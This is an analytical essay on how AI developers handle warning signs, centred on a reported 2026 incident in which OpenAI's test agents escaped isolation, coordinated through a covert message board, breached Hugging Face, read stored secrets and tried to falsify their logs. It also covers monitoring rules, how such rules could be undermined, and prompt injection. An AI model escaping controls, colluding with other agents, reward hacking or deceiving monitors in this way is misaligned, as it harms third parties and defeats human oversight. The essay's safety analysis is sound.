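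People can usually restart a system after a temporary halt, so halting leaves them free to act on what they learn later. The simple formula leaves out this advantage, which favors stopping at a somewhat lower probability of catastrophe when the loss would be irreversible. The advantage shrinks if the halt itself does permanent harm, for example by interrupting medical care.

Rudner raised the same difficulty with the first atomic bomb. He wondered how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, why they had thought it high enough, and whether they had ever consciously asked the question. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that people find it hard to grasp the difference between everyday reliability and the extreme confidence needed to rule out a catastrophe.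 They are prone to scope insensitivity, reacting in much the same way to quantities of very different sizes.

That paper recommends making catastrophe less likely by design and adding strong, independent layers of defense. Independence is hard to achieve, as the misplaced confidence in Macondo's cement suggests. Rasmussen's account of Zeebrugge is a reason to also test each layer regularly, because a layer can stop working long before anyone needs it.

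## Warnings inside OpenAI before its agents breached Hugging Face

OpenAI tests its most capable models in isolation from the internet and from each other. In July 2026, AI agents under test escaped this isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The isolation had already failed at least six weeks earlier, and OpenAI's staff had noticed trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5.

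The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and it turns off some safeguards during them to measure the model's full ability. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The account of what staff saw and decided comes mainly from a technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

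### The warnings of May and June

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for each other. The team also saw agents reaching the internet. OpenAI had not authorized either activity. It has not said which team this was, whom the team told, or whether anyone considered stopping the work.

On June 27 a security tool detected probing of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test, in which agents were using a shared internal service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the company did not need to stop the test. The agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before, and they used it for another week.

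Tracing the alert to a test explained the probing but did not make it harmless. The staff may have continued because they expected a hacking test to set off hacking alarms. That would be a poor reason, because OpenAI had asked the agents to attack practice targets, not its own network. At Macondo, too, the crew stopped worrying about a failed test once someone offered an explanation for it. This comparison is speculative because OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons.

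### The repair and the restart

The agents' heavy use crashed the shared service late on July 4. While restoring it the next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and spent July 5 and 6 fixing the weaknesses they found. OpenAI also reported a flaw to the software's maker. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.

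On July 6, three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed, but another succeeded just after midnight Universal Time on July 8.

OpenAI responded much more strictly in July than in June, this time shutting something down. But the engineers repaired the service without addressing why the agents kept misusing it. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar behavior, and rebuilding the service could not undo what the model had learned.

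The leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. A team had seen the board in May, and by OpenAI's account the June responders had traced the alert to it. OpenAI's security responders therefore seem to have had the missing information eight days before its leaders needed it. This looks like structural secrecy, since there is no evidence that anyone hid anything. As a side effect, the engineers' rebuild also wiped the board, removing a symptom the leaders had not known about.

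### The breach and its discovery

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16 but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained control of part of its research computing. OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed it on July 21. It reported no effect on its customers' data.

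Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week. This was partly because it did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts, on these tests. OpenAI estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. They may do worse in the next incident, because OpenAI improved their detection using what it learned from this one.

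### A lowered standard or a missing one

OpenAI had a clear standard that these tests should run without internet access or contact between agents, but it apparently lacked a clear rule for what staff should do when agents violated it. The company already had a response plan for AI safety incidents. After the breach, it began to specify which behavior staff must report, which teams must respond, who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it. These additions suggest that the plan left much of this unclear in June.

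The June 27 decision comes closest to normalization of deviance. Staff saw a departure from the standard, investigated it and let the test continue. But OpenAI's record contains only one such decision, unlike NASA's, and there is no sign that the responders on July 5 treated it as a precedent. They considered the compromise serious and took the service offline.

The message board fits normalization of deviance a little better than the compromise does, because staff saw it in May and June and nobody had dealt with the underlying behavior by July. But nobody is known to have declared it acceptable. The published facts fit a simpler explanation, in which the people who saw the behavior had no clear duty to report it and the people who could have acted did not know about it.

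Normalization may still have affected how staff saw the agents' cheating. OpenAI describes "reward hacking," in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, as a common problem found in every leading language model. It had corrected most of the cases it noticed. Engineers who see models cheat every week could easily see an agent that leaves notes for other agents as one more example. Vaughan would call this a routine signal. In a later review, OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more frequent during one training run. Showing that familiarity dulled the response would require messages or notes that staff wrote in May and June.

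Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count several missed chances going back to late May. Both are right about the sequence of events, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff had correctly dismissed, so it is hard to judge how alarming the June alert should have looked at the time.

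OpenAI judged its handling of the early warnings slightly more harshly in one of two documents it published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, it wrote that they "should have," and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

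### Cost and schedule

OpenAI's published account gives hardly any reasons for the decisions made between late May and July 7, and cost and schedule are not among them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The lack of a stated cost motive is therefore weak evidence that cost played no part.

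The best evidence of schedule pressure comes from months before the breach, when two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article based on the messages. The employees said no new security measures followed.

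OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article.

If the New York Times is right, schedule pressure helped keep monitoring weak, and better monitoring might have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face. But it is not known whether the emails concerned this test, and they do not show why the on-call staff let it continue on June 27. A release deadline would also be an odd reason to protect work on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, although the tests also included GPT-5.6 Sol.

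Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some employees who took security concerns to top leaders and the board concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Their complaints were about outsiders stealing the company's technology, so they are evidence about its general priorities but not about the decisions of June and July.

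In June, OpenAI could have paused one test of an unreleased model without cutting off any customers, probably with little expense or delay. After the breach it halted much more, including some training of models it planned to release, which it said brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research." If the staff kept the test running in June to avoid expense or delay, they should have compared pausing it with the larger halt that a breach could force.

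### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate the agents' behavior. Three researchers spent six days at the company and reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

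The investigators' work supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did between July 7 and 13, but it contains almost nothing about what the staff did. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and the test. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. Although the agreed period began on June 26, nearly all the records dated from July 7 or later. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

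OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the published findings, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted a removal. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting and editing choices.

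OpenAI is the only source for most of the organizational timeline, including the advice of June 27 and what its leaders did not know in July. Its admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the company, but it is harder to assess what it left out. The Rogers Commission questioned Thiokol's engineers and NASA's managers in public and obtained their memos, but nobody has published comparable testimony from OpenAI's responders. Some may still emerge, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI is also still reviewing its response process.

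### The 30-minute rule

After the breach, OpenAI connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a 24-hour alarm system and now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. For the most severe alerts, the system pages researchers and security engineers. If they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

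The rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, the test continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, the staff would have to show that there was no reason to stop it. If the evidence is unclear when the half hour ends, the activity should pause, even if nobody has proved that it is dangerous.

The rule would probably have changed the outcome of both earlier alerts. The June responders had confirmed that the agents were probing the network, so they could not honestly have called the alert false. On July 19, even if notification and review had taken a full hour, the pause would have come by 13:03, before the agents read the company's secrets at 14:43. This assumes that OpenAI would have classed both alerts as severe and that the rule covers them. OpenAI announced the rule for its chain-of-thought monitors, whereas both alerts came from an ordinary security tool,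 but the company says it is also writing criteria for escalating security signals.

Pausing by default makes sense when pauses are cheap. Suppose that 98 of every 100 severe alerts are false, that a pause costs $20,000, and that each real alert would otherwise lead to a $20 million loss. If staff could not tell which alerts were real and paused every time, they would waste about $2 million on false alarms and prevent $40 million in losses. But if each pause cost $1 million, the false alarms would cost $98 million, and managers would have a good argument for relaxing the rule. Pressure to relax it is therefore most likely during the company's largest and most expensive training runs.

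The rule's effect depends heavily on how strictly staff interpret "conclusively." At the same rate of 98 false alerts in 100, a responder who cleared any alert that was 95 percent likely to be false could clear all of them without investigating. Staff could also undermine the rule by treating an alert as false once they had found its source, as the June responders may have done, or by classifying fewer alerts as severe, much as NASA downgraded the foam strike on STS-112.

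OpenAI's wording also leaves staff some discretion, because they are "expected" to pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the rule more firmly, saying that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in time. OpenAI is still building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, which gives the company a continuing reason to reduce the monitoring.

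OpenAI could show that the rule works by publishing how many severe alerts it receives, how many its staff clear within 30 minutes and how many lead to a pause. Outside auditors could recheck a sample of the cleared alerts, and the company could test its responders with realistic, unannounced false alarms. The most convincing evidence would be a pause in an expensive run, shortly before a release, over an alert that later proved false, provided nobody then required stronger evidence for a pause. A year without pauses would be hard to interpret, because the models might have behaved well or staff might have cleared alerts too easily.

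The rule also depends on staff who are willing to stop expensive work without proof of danger. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the breach. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, one of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact, and he says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach. It has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three wrote in an open letter that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak up. If so, a responder who is unsure about an alert may also hesitate to pause a run that senior managers want to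 finish.

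## AI developers' safety policies and release decisions

OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face breach is evidence about one company over a few months. In September 2026 Barkett and colleagues made a broader argument, that the leading AI developers already meet the conditions in which organizations drift toward disaster. They drew four conditions from Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant:

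- Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes a safety test that might delay a release look like an obstacle.
- Each generation of models that companies release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.
- Safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and incentives, so a warning may not reach the people who could act on it.
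- Developers write their own safety rules, run the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work on the 737 MAX.

The last condition is the easiest to confirm, because developers publish their rules and anyone can see who enforces them. The evidence for the other conditions is weaker. Barkett and colleagues rely largely on the public departures of safety researchers and on general writing about AI races, and they cite no memo or meeting in which a developer accepted a fault it had once rejected.

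Barkett and colleagues admit that until a failure occurs, their evidence also fits companies that are honestly learning. They also note that engineers can measure how much of an O-ring has burned away, but often cannot tell whether a model's odd behavior is a fault. They add that AI developers employ many people who study these dangers, which NASA and Boeing did not do to the same extent. They argue that awareness gives little protection if the organization stays the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

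One proposed test is whether changes in a developer's rules follow safety findings or competitive pressure. The public record since 2024 is long enough to apply a rough version of this test.

### Rules that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability needs them during development.

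One clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a one-sentence version of the clause that left out these conditions.

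Decision theory offers some support for such a clause. Suppose pausing would cost a company 10 and a disaster would cost 1,000, so the company should pause if the chance of disaster exceeds 1 percent. If customers would move to less careful rivals, the pause might prevent only a tenth of the expected loss. The threshold would then rise to 10 percent, even with no change in the estimated chance of disaster.

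Even if each company applies the formula correctly, the industry as a whole can take a risk it would be better off avoiding. Suppose there are five such companies and the danger is 8 percent. None should pause alone, because 8 percent is below the 10 percent threshold. But if all five paused together, they would pay 50 to prevent the whole loss of 1,000, which is worthwhile whenever the danger is above 5 percent.

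OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stricter than its rival's only partly limits the damage. If one company lowers its safeguards to just above those of the most careless developer, a third company can cite both to justify lowering its own. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of the later decisions described here.

OpenAI's reasons for the revision included more frequent releases and the growing number of developers. Competition was therefore part of the context, though OpenAI named no particular rival's release. The Decoder notes that the revision came soon after reports that the company had shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI gave self-improving AI its own category but stopped tracking models' persuasive abilities under the framework, saying that these did not fit its criteria for severe harm.

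Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, included a similar clause in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act, but it did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

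Anthropic had also relaxed its rules when they proved hard to meet. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of revisions, the company once finished its tests three days after a three-month deadline. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because, it said, the short deadline had led to rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it first put its main security standard into effect, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that few employees could steal a model, and that the misuse it feared would more likely come from outsiders getting around the safeguards.

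These changes resemble the step in NASA's cycle when officials accepted a departure in writing. Unlike NASA's engineers with the O-rings, Anthropic knew it was changing the standard and published its reasons. The reasons are plausible, but the timing suggests that the company looked for them because of a deadline.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic first published its policy in 2023, it promised to pause development if a model was about to reach the next danger level before adequate safeguards were ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced that promise with narrower ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) differs from the 2025 version on several points that affect when the company would stop:

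| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain test results | Treat a model as dangerous unless Anthropic can show that it is well below the threshold | Publish an assessment of the risk every three to six months |
| Safeguards not ready | Use equally strong temporary measures, or else withdraw the model; pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | Promise to delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors have strong safeguards |
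| Misaligned AI | Show that the risk is acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Report the risk; expect to have a strong argument against sabotage, but do not guarantee it |
| Careless rivals | May lower safeguards | May continue, but the board and an outside trust must approve if the argument depends heavily on rivals' risks |
| Outside review | Yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus a public review of the risk assessment in some cases |

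Anthropic's two conditions for a delay do not commit it to stopping if several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic considers this situation likely, and competition would be fiercest then. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which any company could do without a policy.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that test results had been ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The other two reasons were a political climate hostile to regulation and future safeguards that no company could achieve alone. For example, the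 research organization RAND had called its own highest security standard "currently not possible."

Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the future safeguards so loosely that they would be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it admitted that it could not keep the stricter promise. It also wrote that no careless rival had yet forced it to change the rule, so it acted in anticipation of competition.

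Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). A model that crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

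This is unusually direct testimony about how the cost of stopping can influence beliefs about danger. The speaker was defending the new policy, so he had a reason to stress the old one's faults. But the company's records show how much room there was for such influence. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but said that this possibility was becoming hard to rule out and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like.

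In the February revision, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a much higher one for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and another for models with the access and ability to carry out serious sabotage. The sabotage threshold covers much of the same danger, but reaching it requires Anthropic only to report the risk, not to prove it acceptable. Removing the automatic pause probably made honest assessments easier, because admitting danger now has milder consequences, but it also makes those assessments less likely to lead to a pause.

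Anthropic openly decided to change its standard, so the revision was not normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense. An open decision with stated reasons is also one sign that a change is justified. But Anthropic had not found that its models were safer than it had thought. Its case depends on whether a pause by one company would reduce the total danger, and the policy does not estimate that effect.

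Anthropic tightened some of the oversight in later revisions. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body in the table, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. However, Gallagher points out that Anthropic wrote a separate, vaguer document to comply with California's AI safety law, so its more detailed policy is not legally binding.

### Disputed readings of the rules

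A developer can also keep its rules but interpret them leniently. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated High in cybersecurity. Writing for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety promises, Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI did not fully apply them.

OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It said it had no robust test for that ability. The AI safety writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear.

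The framework partly supports OpenAI. In its table of requirements, OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities could get around the company's monitoring, which may be why it had the combination in mind. But the requirement itself, which covers large-scale use inside the company, does not mention the second ability.

OpenAI's reading also reverses the burden of proof. If the safeguards apply only after a model has been shown to be able to work alone, and nobody can reliably test for that, they may never apply. The NRC's staff faced a similar Catch-22 at Davis-Besse.

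Gallagher describes two other disputes:

- xAI set a rule in August 2025 that it would not release a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released one that scored 71.9 percent, explaining that the limit did not apply to a model designed for programming.
- Google released an update that more than doubled a model's score on a reasoning test, from 31.1 to 84.6 percent. It said that its evaluation of the older model still applied and that additional tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week later it announced a new model, which Gallagher suspects had been running the update all along.

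If Gallagher is right about Google, the company's reasoning resembled NASA's use of "in-family," which let an earlier review cover a new event because it looked like a previous one. The xAI case is easier to judge because the company had published a numerical limit and exceeded it within days. That is too fast for gradual drift, and it seems more likely that xAI was never prepared to let the limit delay a release.

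The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its list leaves out releases in which companies followed their rules. Nobody outside the companies knows how many models they delayed or changed because of a safety framework. The disputes show that companies can relax their rules under commercial pressure, but not how often they do.

### The pauses of August 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, while researchers did smaller runs to gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

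A second finding contributed to the slowdown. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reports that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the breach. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as a step the framework required.

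In August, OpenAI treated the lack of proof that Astra was below the Critical level as a reason to apply several safeguards. Its reasoning about GPT-5.3-Codex in February had been almost the opposite, since it took the lack of a reliable test for autonomy as a reason not to apply a safeguard.

OpenAI's response was still milder than the strictest reading of its framework required. OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It let work on Astra continue where the new controls were in place, presumably because it considered those controls adequate. In 2025 it had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on August 18 it was still planning to revise it. OpenAI therefore had to work out what safeguards a Critical model required while it was already developing a model that might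 be Critical.

### A release that OpenAI canceled

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected to use it in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex the following month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One measured whether the model stayed within the tasks users had authorized, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

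OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence against the claim that AI developers simply keep accepting more risk. Nobody had shown that the model would cause a disaster, but OpenAI canceled the release weeks before it was due because the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. NASA's reviewers also compared each damaged O-ring with earlier damage, but they took the similarity as a reason to fly. OpenAI used its earlier model as a minimum standard, which makes gradual decline harder.

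If each model only has to match its predecessor, a fault that the whole series shares will never block a release. A fixed limit, such as a maximum rate of unauthorized actions, would catch that fault.

Stopping also caused fairly little disruption. Customers could keep using the existing models, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (2026). The cancellation delayed OpenAI by roughly a month compared with its October plan. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

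The release of GPT-6.2 Astra does not by itself mean that OpenAI gave in to pressure, since a company that repairs a fault should be able to proceed. The decision would look like learning if the new model did clearly better on the same two evaluations under the same standard. If the model had the same problems and OpenAI had found reasons to tolerate them, the release would look like normalization of deviance.

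Barkett and colleagues' test gives a mixed result on this record. OpenAI's clause on rivals and Anthropic's February revision loosened the companies' promises about future situations in response to competition, but OpenAI's stops in August and September followed particular safety findings.

The test is less decisive than it sounds, because a developer with a careless rival can legitimately expect less benefit from a pause. A safety finding can also coincide with other pressures. After the breach, OpenAI faced intense public attention and legal inquiries, so even a company that cared only about its reputation might have canceled a model that was bad at staying within its authorized tasks.

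### Shlegeris's doubt about catching an AI

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, predicted in 2024 that even dramatic evidence might not make a developer slow down or withdraw a model. His essay *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do most of its research. A monitor catches one trying to escape. Some employees want to shut the model down, but others reply that models often do strange things, that one incident is weak evidence of the model's aims, and that competitors will not stop.

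Events in 2026 partly contradict him. OpenAI slowed down, at considerable expense, after catching its agents in serious misconduct. It also canceled a later model over evidence much less dramatic than an escape.

But Shlegeris was right about the warnings that only OpenAI's staff had seen. The staff noticed the agents' unauthorized activity in late May, late June and early July, and each time the work continued or restarted within days. The long pauses came only after the agents had broken into another company and that company had announced it. OpenAI may have decided differently because there was an outside victim, since an internal incident would have been much easier to explain away.

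OpenAI also slowed the training of new models but kept GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach, in use. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that METR's investigators used the model to analyze the agents' records and warned that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Shlegeris's scenario was also harder than anything OpenAI faced that summer. In his example, shutting down the model would halt most of the company's research, whereas OpenAI could pause some training and keep its engineers and other models working. His doubt about the harder case remains untested.

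### Calls for a collective slowdown

In July 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. According to Platformer, the signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September Amodei himself publicly called to "pace the frontier." OpenAI also promised to support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

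These statements are evidence against normalization in one respect. The signatories asked the government to help them stop, so they evidently regard the danger as serious and unresolved, whereas NASA's managers thought foam strikes were a maintenance problem.

The companies' calls for a slowdown are weaker evidence about what they will accept. A company gives up far less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone, and it can continue at full speed until the others agree. According to Platformer, investors have dismissed the talk of a slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to capture regulation in their own favor. The more charitable explanation is that the companies are in the same position as the five in the example, where each has a sound reason to continue when deciding alone and to want a joint pause. Both explanations predict the same behavior until a government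 offers to coordinate a joint pause.

### A failure of control or a near takeover

How much the incidents justify slowing down depends on what kind of failures they were. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) treat them mainly as security failures. They argue that known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and that OpenAI had not used them. They recommend investing in better controls, making developers liable for what their agents do, and setting standards for how the companies organize safety work. In their view, an extra dollar spent on control will probably do more good than one spent on making the models themselves well behaved.

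Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, drew a far more alarming conclusion from the same events, writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover," according to Platformer. She pointed to the scale of the agents' cooperation, their ambition and their deceptiveness. She expected that within six months agents would be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company.

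Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize that the agents did little serious harm and hid their actions badly, so people discovered the problem early, while Cotra emphasizes how little would have had to change for the outcome to be worse. Experiments on near misses suggest that readers of the first account will tend to accept more risk than readers of the second, even though the facts are the same.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not use their account to excuse the companies, and they admit that they were too confident that developers would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They still expect problems to become visible while they are small.

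That expectation is reasonable only if people respond to the small problems. OpenAI's staff saw several and did not stop the behavior. The agents also tried repeatedly to falsify the records of their actions, mostly without success, and a more capable model might succeed more often. Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that stronger controls would have prevented this breach. But someone still has to act on the alarms, so the organizational standards they propose matter at least as much as the technical tools.

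### What now counts as enough evidence to continue

Anthropic's new policy requires it to publish reports explaining why it believes the risks are acceptable. In one report, it claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR examined this claim in October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

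METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

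METR's agreement and its criticism are compatible because they concern different questions. Someone can think a bridge will probably hold for now because traffic is light, and also think the engineer's report on its cables is poor.

Invented numbers show how quickly this kind of safety can disappear. Suppose the evidence leaves a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned, a 1 percent chance that it could carry out a catastrophe if it were, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall danger is

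0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

If the next model has a 50 percent chance of being capable enough and nothing else improves, the danger becomes

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 1 in 40

The evidence about alignment is equally weak in both cases. This weakness hardly matters in the first case, but it has become the main reason to worry in the second.

In its February policy, Anthropic accepted that an early argument against sabotage might "rely heavily on capability limitations," but expected developers to need evidence later about monitoring and about whether the models were inclined to deceive. Continuing on the basis of METR's best guess is therefore consistent with the policy and is not by itself a sign of drift. It would be a sign of drift if Anthropic's models became much more capable and the company cited its earlier reports, or the lack of a catastrophe, instead of providing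 the missing evidence.

The review is a useful protection against that. METR, an outside group, saw nonpublic material and published a critical opinion. The Columbia engineers' doubts about foam never received that kind of outside review before the accident. But METR can only advise, and Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether an assessment is adequate.

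Anthropic's policy also calls for "very high evidentiary standards" once AI systems do much of the research behind the risk assessments, because the systems might manipulate the evidence. Anthropic lists this requirement among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it has said it cannot commit to following alone.

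## Heavy users of AI and the growing cost of switching it off

Businesses and government agencies that use AI also have to decide how much evidence of danger would make them stop. In a December 2025 essay, "The Normalization of Deviance in AI," the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that many of them are already becoming less cautious because usually nothing goes wrong. They let AI agents take consequential actions even though outsiders can sometimes take control of those agents.

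AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in the web pages, documents or messages that an agent can read as it works. The model receives this text along with the user's instructions and cannot reliably identify whose instructions to follow.

Rehberger wrote that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." Willison (2025) discussed Rehberger's essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* and asked whether anyone would care about the weakness before it caused a loss large enough to make headlines.

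A record without incidents is weaker evidence about attackers than about mechanical parts such as the space shuttle's O-rings. The weather at the launch pad did not depend on what the shuttle was carrying, but attackers have more reason to try once agents control more money and data. A company that starts with low-value tasks and adds riskier ones after each quarter without incidents is relying on a record from when attackers had little to gain.

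Rehberger uses Vaughan's term loosely. NASA had a written standard that allowed no O-ring damage, whereas a company that buys an agent with a known weakness may never have had a rule against doing so. The standard here belongs to the security profession more than to any one company. Shostack + Associates' *Secure By Design roundup* (2026), which recommends Rehberger's essay, criticizes the growing acceptance of defenses for AI that would be shocking in any other context.

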